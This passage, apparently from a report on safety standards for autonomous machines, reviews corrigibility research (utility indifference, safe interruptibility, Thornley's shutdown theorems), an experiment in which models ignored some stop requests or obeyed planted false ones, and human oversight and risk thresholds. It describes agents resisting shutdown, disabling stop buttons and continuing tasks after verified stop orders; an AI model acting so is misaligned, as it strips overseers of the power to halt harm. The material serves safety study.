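They then tried to write a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, for an agent with a shutdown button. A fixed reward for shutting down does not work well, because if it is too low, the agent gains by preventing people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent gains by getting the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful. Goldstein and Robinson nevertheless defend agents that seek shutdown in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They argue that an AI that escaped control would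 shut itself down, and that the risk of it manipulating people into pressing the button is not so serious. An armed drone seems a poor candidate for this design, because threatening people is an obvious way to get them to press the button.

Utility indifference, which Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed, adjusts the reward so that the agent gains nothing either way. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives its normal utility *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives a shutdown utility *U*ₛ plus a correction that depends on its earlier action *a*:

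*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed; *a*]

If normal work is worth 50 and shutting down is worth 5, adding a correction of 45 to the shutdown case makes both worth 50. The agent shuts down when told to and will not give up any value to change the chance of the shutdown button being pressed.

However, the agent also won't sacrifice any value to keep shutdown working. Suppose it runs the warehouse and writes new software for the forklifts, and making them obey the stop command would reduce the value of its normal work from 50 to 49. Without that feature, the forklifts would keep running after someone pressed the shutdown button, which *U*ₛ would score very badly. But the correction fully offsets this loss, so the agent leaves the feature out.

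In the second failure, the agent arranges to be shut down when it gets bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads. Since the correction uses the average over unpressed cases, the agent values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news" and think a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might fix it. They consider the forklift problem harder.

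*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that can be applied to any goal. It claims that the method meets all the requirements for the shutdown button and can be extended to cover systems the agent builds. The off-switch game, by contrast, works only if the agent is already trying to do what people want.

A standard could turn several of these conditions into tests without specifying how the agent should reason. An assessor could press the stop button and check that the agent and everything it has built or started reach a safe state within two seconds. The assessor could also disconnect the button and check whether the agent reports the fault. Manipulation is much harder to test for, because if the agent deceives the assessor, the assessor will record a pass.

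### Safe interruptibility

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied agents that are still learning by trial and error. If staff often interrupt a robot and it loses reward each time, it may learn to avoid interruptions, "for example by disabling the red button", according to *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns an equally good policy for the uninterrupted task whether or not people interrupt its training.

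Some learning methods are already safely interruptible. Suppose an aisle leads to a shelf worth 10, but staff stop the robot in the aisle half the time, and the robot then gets nothing. A method called Sarsa learns from what the robot actually did next, so it would value the aisle at about 5. Q-learning uses the best available next step, whether or not the robot took it, so it would still value the aisle at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change.

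*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to groups of agents and notes that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". The difficulty is keeping agents from learning to avoid it. But safe interruptibility covers only what an agent learns from interruptions. A planning agent could still infer from other knowledge that shutdown would keep it from finishing its task. The property can also be undesirable. If staff stop the robot because people work in that aisle, it should probably learn to go another way.

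A standard could require a developer to train two copies of a system, one with interruptions and one without, and to show that they perform equally well when nobody interrupts them. This is feasible for a small warehouse robot but very expensive for a large general-purpose model. An outside assessor would also need access to the training process.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

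Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, argues that the failures so far reflect a more general difficulty than not having found the right utility function. He considers an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. His first theorem has six conditions, most of them mild, such as thinking at least one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. An agent that meets them will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed.

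The second theorem shows why a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent finds between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it ranks any two options or treats them as exactly equal, it can be indifferent in at most six pairs. For example, if three facts in a short run are as good as three in a long run, then four in the long run must be better than three in the short one. In at least 30 pairs, then, the agent has a reason to influence the button.

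The third theorem concerns patience. On Thornley's assumptions, an agent that would give up 50 facts now to find 101 in the next step would also give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. More patient agents are generally more useful, but they will also give up more to control the shutdown button.

Developers could try to train agents not to tamper with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts this would give much assurance, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods of tampering it encountered in training, or its aversion to tampering might be too weak when more is at stake.

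Thorstad replies that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A request is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that gives weight to human wishes would not be indifferent between obeying it and tampering. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thorstad mainly targets the argument that AI threatens human survival, and he shows that it needs further assumptions. The case for a safety standard needs much weaker assumptions, because a drone that ignores a stop command can kill people without threatening humanity. An assessor also can't assume that the drone's software gives weight to human wishes, since that is part of what the test should establish.

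Thornley's preferred way out is to drop completeness. An agent could have no preference between a short run and a long one, and still have none after somebody adds a fact to one of them. By Thorstad's account, Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this in 2026, in small grid worlds where the agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. They measured neutrality as

−Σ *p*(*l*) log₂ *p*(*l*)

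where *p*(*l*) is the probability that a run has length *l*. With two possible lengths, neutrality is highest when each has probability one half. The agents came close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of run.

Thorstad objects that the usefulness measure ignores how many coins a neutral agent gives up. If a short run yields at most 1 coin and a long run 100, a neutral agent collects 50.5 on average and an ordinary agent that always extends the run collects 100, yet both receive a perfect usefulness score. A more direct problem for a stop requirement is that a perfectly neutral agent in such a grid world still delays its shutdown half the time, so a standard would need a separate rule that the agent obey a stop command.

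An assessor can't observe an agent's preferences directly, but can infer them from what the agent gives up. A test could let the agent delay or hasten a simulated shutdown by giving up varying amounts of task performance, and record how often it does so. A standard could then require that the agent never give up any performance to change the timing of shutdown in this test.

### Nayebi's ordered goals

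Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of the shutdown requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment of a certain kind. These environments include a way to tamper with the reward and disasters that the reward wrongly scores as good. He therefore separates the agent's goals into five parts, in order of priority:

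1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for bypassing the human. Weights of 400, 300, 200, 100 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the task is always worth between −20 and 20 points and an irreversible action gets the full penalty of −1 on the fourth score. Deferring gets +1 on the first score and acting without permission gets −1. For the box-moving robot with the supervisor who errs 20% of the time, leaving aside the middle three scores, deferring is worth 400 + 6.8 and acting is worth −400 + 7, so the robot now waits, and it would do so however often the supervisor was wrong.

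Making the robot ask before every action solves the problem of the mistaken supervisor. But the supervisor would have to approve each box, and a patrol drone with a jammed radio would wait for an answer that never came. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so an agent can meet the shutdown requirements and still do harm on average. His guarantee of benefit assumes that a vigilant human switches the agent off whenever the evidence favours shutdown.

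A developer would have to train a model to estimate the five scores. Nayebi bounds the chance of failure in terms of the estimation error, which in the single-step result is the largest error in any possible situation. With the weights above and perfect planning, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires the total score to be accurate to within about 0.1 points in every situation, although the choice between waiting and acting changes it by 800. An assessor can test only a sample of situations. A demand for proof that a system never resists shutdown would be hard to meet for the same reason.

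A standard could still require the agent to follow the order of priorities. The assessor would test this by putting the priorities in conflict, for instance by offering the agent larger and larger gains on its task if it skips asking for permission, and checking that it still asks each time.

### How models respond to stop requests

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting a stop request into records of coding and computer tasks. Each model received 3,000 requests in each of three settings, and could use a tool to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. Across all models, 0.8% to 3.6% of responses failed to comply, depending on the setting. The older models in Munirathinam's test did far worse, although the two tests differ in other ways.

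The signature made a large difference. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents. In the last column, the agent had no signature tool and the researchers hid a false stop request in data it read during its task, so stopping was a mistake.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature tool available | Failed to comply, no signature tool | Stopped for a false request |
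|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When requests were unsigned, Gemini obeyed almost all the genuine ones and most of the false ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests, but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. A standard that measured only obedience would favour Gemini, and an enemy could then ground a drone running Gemini by planting a message. The standard should therefore limit both kinds of error and require authenticated commands.

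An agent may fail to comply with a stop request even after authenticating it. In the setting based on real developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the agent had verified the signature. Some agents gave unfinished work as the reason. After a warning that the budget was nearly used up and an order to stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In most failures in the two settings based on benchmarks, the agent did not explicitly refuse or ask for a delay, and usually just issued its next command. An assessor therefore has to record what the agent does after the request as well as what it writes.

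The wording of the request also affects compliance. In the developer conversations, models failed to comply with 2.7% of direct orders to stop but only 0.3% of notices that the task had been cancelled. Thorstad cites an experiment at Google DeepMind in which clearer instructions removed all resistance in three leading models. A standard could fix the exact wording of the stop command, but assessors should also try other wordings, since an operator in an emergency may not remember the official one. Assessors would also need realistic tasks, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

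If the warehouse robot's stop signal bypasses the model and goes straight to the brakes, the stop circuit has to check the signature itself.

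## What the human controller must be able to do

For a stop circuit to prevent harm, a person has to notice the trouble, understand it, decide to act, reach a working control point and send the command before the harm happens. The two-second rule covers none of the steps before the command, because the two seconds start only when the person sends it.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36. The UK government had promised parliament that humans would always control its weapons. But its defence ministry had said it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on them by itself, and thought this could be legal. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets a mission's parameters, so a bare promise of human control rules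 out very little.

It demanded human control over each attack. The operator needs adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested the target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need separate thought.

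The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two more general conditions in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an act only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons do. The second, tracing, requires at least one designer or user to understand what the system can do and know that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Unlike Article 36, the philosophers don't require a human to start every attack.

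The loss of a British Tornado jet shows what the conditions require. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down the jet as it returned to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just the known threat from Iraq. The jet's identification transponder had failed without its crew knowing, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

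Patriot failed the tracking condition. The crew fired because they thought an enemy missile was attacking them, but the system responded to a flight path and a missing signal. It could have made the same mistake with any friendly jet that descended in the same way with a failed transponder.

It is harder to judge whether Patriot met the tracing condition. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* that he urged the Army in 1992 to be cautious with the system's automatic mode, without success. He understood the system's limits but had no authority over the battery, and those who did had learned to trust the system. The condition requires the same person to have both understanding and responsibility, so Patriot probably failed it too.

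An assessor would struggle to test either condition. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous. The "appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy on autonomous weapons and the effective oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act are official alternatives, but they are hardly more exact. Hawley says that the US military has never clearly defined its own requirement for "positive human control", and that developers claim to meet it with little more than a "warm body" at the control station. Article 36's list is easier to test, because a trial can show whether operators received particular information and whether the weapon waited for a human to act.

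### Meaningful human command

Some military researchers object to the demand for control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that direct control often needs a steady radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, and that it gives up the speed armed forces want from autonomy. The paper proposes replacing it with a version of mission command, the practice in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

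Hepworth and colleagues give an invented example in which a robotic vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. It offers three routes, and the commander picks one with partial cover. The vehicle must report back with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for approval, which the commander gives when it is partway along. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, similar to what one would expect from a human subordinate.

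By the time the commander approved the detour, there was little left to decide. An armed drone with the same design could exceed its limits whenever an enemy jammed the link, even if ignoring the limit seems sensible when a soldier's life is at stake. A standard could still let a machine relax some limits if it separated them from those the machine may never exceed, such as the boundary of the area in which it may fire. Assessors would then have to test both kinds of limit with the link cut.

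### A time budget

Part of the demand for human control becomes testable when it is written as a time budget. Measured from the moment the trouble starts, the steps must satisfy

*t*(detect) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(transmit) + *t*(respond) < *t*(harm)

Suppose the warehouse robot turns towards a worker at 2 metres per second. The supervisor takes three seconds to notice, two to understand what is happening and one to decide and press the button. The signal then takes half a second and the brakes another 1.5, for a total of eight seconds. The robot covers 13 metres before the brakes engage and 1.5 metres while they work. It meets the two-second requirement but would still hit a worker who was ten metres away when it turned.

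An alarm that cut detection from three seconds to one would shorten the distance by four metres, while brakes that worked twice as fast would shorten it by only 0.75 metres. A standard that covers only the machine may therefore lead engineers to work on the wrong problem.

In the Tornado case, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to contact headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence found that training had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

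If the operator does not decide in time, the system's default determines whether it fires. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. When operators have too little time to veto a launch reliably, a standard should normally require their approval before the system fires.

Human approval of each shot doesn't work for every weapon. A ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can approve the interception, and failing to fire can also kill people. The human then has to exercise control earlier by deciding where, for how long and against what the automatic mode may operate. According to Article 36, this is how governments justify ship-mounted anti-missile systems, but the British doctrine it examined gave no guidance on how narrow those limits must be.

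### One operator, eight drones

The time budget assumes that the operator is free when trouble starts. Suppose one operator supervises eight patrol drones, each of which raises an alert every 240 seconds, and each alert takes 40 seconds to handle. The operator then receives 8 × 40 = 320 seconds of work every 240 seconds. After an hour, 30 alerts are waiting, and a new one has to wait 20 minutes. At that point the operator controls the drones in name only, even with a working stop button for each one.

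Six drones produce exactly 240 seconds of work. The operator can keep up only if the alerts are evenly spaced and no alert ever takes longer than expected. If they arrive at random, queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator turns to an alert:

*W* = *ρs* ÷ 2(1 − *ρ*)

Here *s* is the handling time of 40 seconds and *ρ* is the share of the operator's time that the alerts take up.

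| Drones | Work per 240 seconds | Share of operator's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 seconds | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 160 seconds | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 200 seconds | 83% | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 240 seconds | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 8 | 320 seconds | 133% | Grows without limit |

With five drones, the operator is idle for a sixth of the time, yet an average alert takes 140 seconds from arrival to decision. A staffing rule based on average workload might accept this even if the harm occurs only 90 seconds after an alert. The formula also underestimates delays in combat, because an enemy can set off all five alerts at once by feeding the drones the same false data. The last alert then waits 160 seconds before the operator starts on it. A standard should therefore base the number of machines per operator on the longest safe wait, and test that number with simultaneous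 alerts.

### How well people supervise machines

Even an operator with enough time may not use that time well because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes despite evidence that the system is wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether a plane belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or fully obscured planes, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received randomly correct or incorrect advice, attributed to a human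 analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer.

The chance of switching after AI advice was 19% among people least familiar with AI, 29% among those with middling familiarity, and 22% among the most familiar. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust a system more without teaching them when to doubt it, although the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised switching by less than two percentage points.

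These figures measure reliance more than bias. The switching rate combines people who accepted good advice with people who accepted bad advice. Participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice planes right, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice. They were members of the public, and trained soldiers may behave differently.

The Patriot operators were trained, but they faced far more friendly planes than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the campaign. Patriot mistakenly shot down two planes, or about one for every 20,000 flights, but by Hawley's count these were two of its 11 engagements. A system that rarely misidentifies planes can therefore still be wrong in nearly a fifth of the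 cases in which it fires.

In the second shootdown, a human intervened and made things worse. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. When electromagnetic interference created a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, apparently just to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The officer had a working control point but did not know, or had forgotten, which state the system was in.

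Drivers of partly automated cars have little time to take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when the car prompted them, without any emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres in 2 seconds and 780 metres in 26. A rule based on the average driver would leave the slowest drivers in danger.

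ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, accounts for this variation by grading how many people could avert the harm. It calls this human ability "controllability", a term TS 8200 applies to the system instead.

| Class | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | In general, everyone |
| C1 | At least 99% |
| C2 | At least 90%, but fewer than 99% |
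| C3 | Fewer than 90% |

Engineers combine the class with how severe the injury could be and how often the situation occurs to determine how strict the requirements on the car's electronics must be. A manufacturer therefore can't just assume that the driver will cope.

Showing that a hazard belongs in a low class requires testing many drivers. Even if only 90% of drivers could avert the harm, 20 in a row would succeed 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can avert it, 29 in a row must succeed. Showing that at least 99% can, with the same confidence, requires 299 in a row.

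A person using an AI agent often sees no sign when something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced either correct code, code with a defect that the automatic checks caught, or code with a defect that they missed. The researchers recorded participants' actions, gaze and physiological responses, and asked how confident they were.

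Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked, and another stopped checking once the system seemed to be doing a good job. When a failure is silent, the detection time in the budget for a stop command has no upper limit.

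There is less evidence on everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Professional developers who know their own code may do better than experimental participants, or they may check less because they are in a hurry.

### False comfort and repair

If people supervise machines this badly, a rule that requires human oversight may do harm. A manufacturer can leave a known weakness for the operator to catch, a regulator can accept this as a safeguard, and the operator can take the blame when the safeguard fails. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system in many respects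 "an unreasonable performance expectation". *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence systems, places the Patriot cases alongside the shootdowns of three airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

Closer supervision is also difficult. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output can't reliably catch its errors, so people must assess its actions while it runs. This requires sustained attention, which people find hard to maintain. The general whose question prompted Hawley's investigation described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

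Defenders of human oversight reply that the failures come from bad interfaces, poor training and understaffing, all of which a standard can address. Kahn and colleagues recommend changes to training, design and organisational processes. The Army team that investigated the Patriot shootdowns called for more effective operator control and more expert crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The Defense Science Board wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control.

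The Army adopted only part of this advice. It added checks on decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the computer's classification. But according to Hawley in 2017, training had not become much longer, operators still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient, and similar errors recurred when tests departed from the script. The partial changes worked poorly, but this doesn't show that adopting all the advice would fail. Hawley points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as places where people manage complex systems reliably, with a culture of constant wariness that is difficult to maintain.

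Better interfaces are probably the most promising fix, because people respond well to failures they can see. A Patriot display that showed "ready launchers will fire automatically" might have saved the F/A-18. But designers can add warnings only for faults they can foresee or detect, and no display will keep an operator alert through months when nothing happens.

A standard should test the operator and the machine together. Assessors could introduce faults without warning, including some that trigger no alarm, while ordinary operators work a full shift with the maximum number of machines. The assessors would record how many operators bring the system to a safe state before the simulated harm occurs. The manufacturer could then count the operator as a safeguard only to the extent that the results support it. If most operators miss a fault in a drone's targeting software when no alarm sounds,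 the drone must detect the fault itself or keep its weapon locked until a human approves each attack using information that doesn't come from that software.

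## How safe is safe enough

Testing ordinary operators through a full shift will show that some of them miss some faults, so a standard has to state how many misses are too many. This number is a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) distinguishes it from risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society or a person is willing to bear. Engineers can measure whether a machine meets a threshold, but not what the threshold should be.

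### Starr and nuclear power

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial reactors, helped pioneer probabilistic risk analysis. He thought technical experts should estimate how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do, and society should decide how much of that harm to accept. According to Khlaaf and West, he saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when experts make that decision instead.

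Individual risk is one person's chance of being killed in a year. Societal risk concerns the chance of a single event that kills many people. Suppose an armed drone patrols a region of a million people, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault makes it kill 100 of them. The average resident's risk is 0.001 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million a year. A government might consider this individual risk very low and still refuse to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 100 people being killed at once.

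In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed two limits on individual risk. The upper limit was 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 per million people, which he considered similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. The lower limit, a target for designers, was "10⁻⁸ (0.1 deaths/yr/million)". The two quoted figures are inconsistent, because 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million people and 0.1 deaths per million is 10⁻⁷.

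Khlaaf and West quote both figures, but the mismatch is already in Starr's abstract. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also repeats it in a 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Starr probably meant 10⁻⁸, because he described the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which his earlier work had put at roughly one in a million a year. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, also read it as 10⁻⁸. The drone above would just meet a target of 10⁻⁷ but miss 10⁻⁸ by a factor of ten.

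Starr wanted a wide gap between the limits because analysts could only estimate the risk of a reactor accident and might be badly wrong. Solomon and Nelson thought that a gap as large as a factor of 10,000 might cancel the benefit of having a number at all. They compared about 90 proposed criteria for nuclear safety and found little consensus. Proposed limits on core melts ranged from 5 in 10 million to 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor per year. People could defend very different numbers with equally plausible arguments.

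After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission held workshops and asked for public comments. In 1982 it proposed that the chance of a large-scale core melt should normally be less than 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. At that limit, a hundred reactors would have one core melt a century on average. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is still the usual benchmark for core damage.

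The NRC's 1983 policy also limited harm to people. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Other accidents killed about one American in 2,000 each year, so the limit was about one in two million a year. For society as a whole, nuclear power should be about as safe as other practical ways of generating electricity, or safer.

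The NRC's advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. One accident that killed 100 people would then count as much as about 251 accidents that each killed one person.

### The scales engineers use

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades each safety function by how reliably it must work. An emergency stop is one such function. The grades are called safety integrity levels (SILs), and Khlaaf and West give these figures for them:

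| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These figures apply to functions needed no more than about once a year. For functions in frequent or constant use, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one in 100 million hours.

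In civil aviation, a failure that would have catastrophic results must be so unlikely that engineers expect it less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about 10% of these to the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk between them:

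10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each type of failure, and the total for the aircraft's systems is one in ten million. Designers must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is.

The US military grades hazards with MIL-STD-882. The current edition, MIL-STD-882E Change 1, is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which amends the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Slides from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (2024) describe a review that could lead to a successor, MIL-STD-882F.

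The standard's risk matrix combines the severity of an accident with its probability over the life of one item, such as a drone. The probabilities below are examples from the standard.

| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
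| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic accident could kill somebody, while a marginal one might cause a worker to miss a day of work. The rating in the matrix determines who has to accept the risk, from a programme manager for a medium risk to the head of acquisition for a high one, but no rating prohibits a system. The head of acquisition can therefore approve a drone with a high risk of killing bystanders.

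Local practice can soften the ratings further. An Air Force supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, counts medium risks as low. A squadron commander or director can approve these risks, and staff review them every three years or when the system changes.

Military and civilian risk scales also use the same words for different probabilities. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, the International Electrotechnical Commission calls a failure "occasional" if its yearly probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For a drone with a ten-year life, an accident rated "occasional" in the military matrix is ten times as likely each year. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, also found no direct alignment between the risk levels of the military and car standards.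 A common standard for civilian and military machines would have to state its probabilities as numbers, with a unit of time.

### Grading the two-second stop

To find the SIL for a stop function, an engineer can start from the yearly risk of death that somebody has decided to accept:

allowed chance of failure = accepted yearly risk ÷ (emergencies per year × chance that a failed stop kills)

Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 50,000 chance each year that the warehouse robot kills somebody. Staff need the stop once a year, and because the robot is light, only one failed stop in 100 would be fatal. The stop can then be allowed to fail 0.2% of the times it is needed, which is SIL 2. If the armed drone also needs one stop a year, but half of failed stops are fatal, the same accepted risk allows a failure rate of only 0.004%, which is SIL 4.

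A defence ministry might accept more risk than the regulator. If it accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance that the drone kills a bystander each year, the drone's stop could also fail 0.2% of the time and would need only SIL 2. The two stops would have the same certificate, although the drone would be 50 times more likely to kill someone. A buyer therefore can't tell from a SIL whether a machine is safe enough without also knowing the accepted risk used to set it.

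A SIL for the stop circuit also does not cover the supervisor. The warehouse procedure in the earlier example failed in 32% of dangerous situations, so it would not reach even SIL 1. A perfect stop circuit would reduce the failure rate only to 28%, because most of the failures happen before anyone presses the button.

Under MIL-STD-882, a missed stop by the light robot might be a marginal accident, but one by the drone would be catastrophic. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening during the machine's life, the robot's risk would be medium and the drone's serious. That probability falls in the "remote" row, which is very broad. A 1 in 2,000 chance of a drone killing a bystander during its life would also count as remote, but in a fleet of 1,000 such drones, there would be a 39% chance that at least one killed a bystander.

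The standard also sorts software into five control categories:

1. The software controls dangerous hardware, and nobody can intervene in time.
2. It controls dangerous hardware, but a person or an independent safeguard has time to intervene.
3. It controls dangerous hardware alongside redundant safeguards, so several things must fail before an accident.
4. It only supplies information that people use to make decisions.
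5. It has no effect on safety.

The software's category and the severity of a possible accident determine how thoroughly engineers must check the software. A drone that chooses its own targets belongs in category 1 if nobody can stop it in time, and a working stop command might move it to category 2. But if an accident could be catastrophic, both categories require the most thorough checks, including analysis of the code, so adding a stop command doesn't reduce the checks required on the targeting software. For the light robot, both categories require a less detailed analysis.

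### Khlaaf and West's critique

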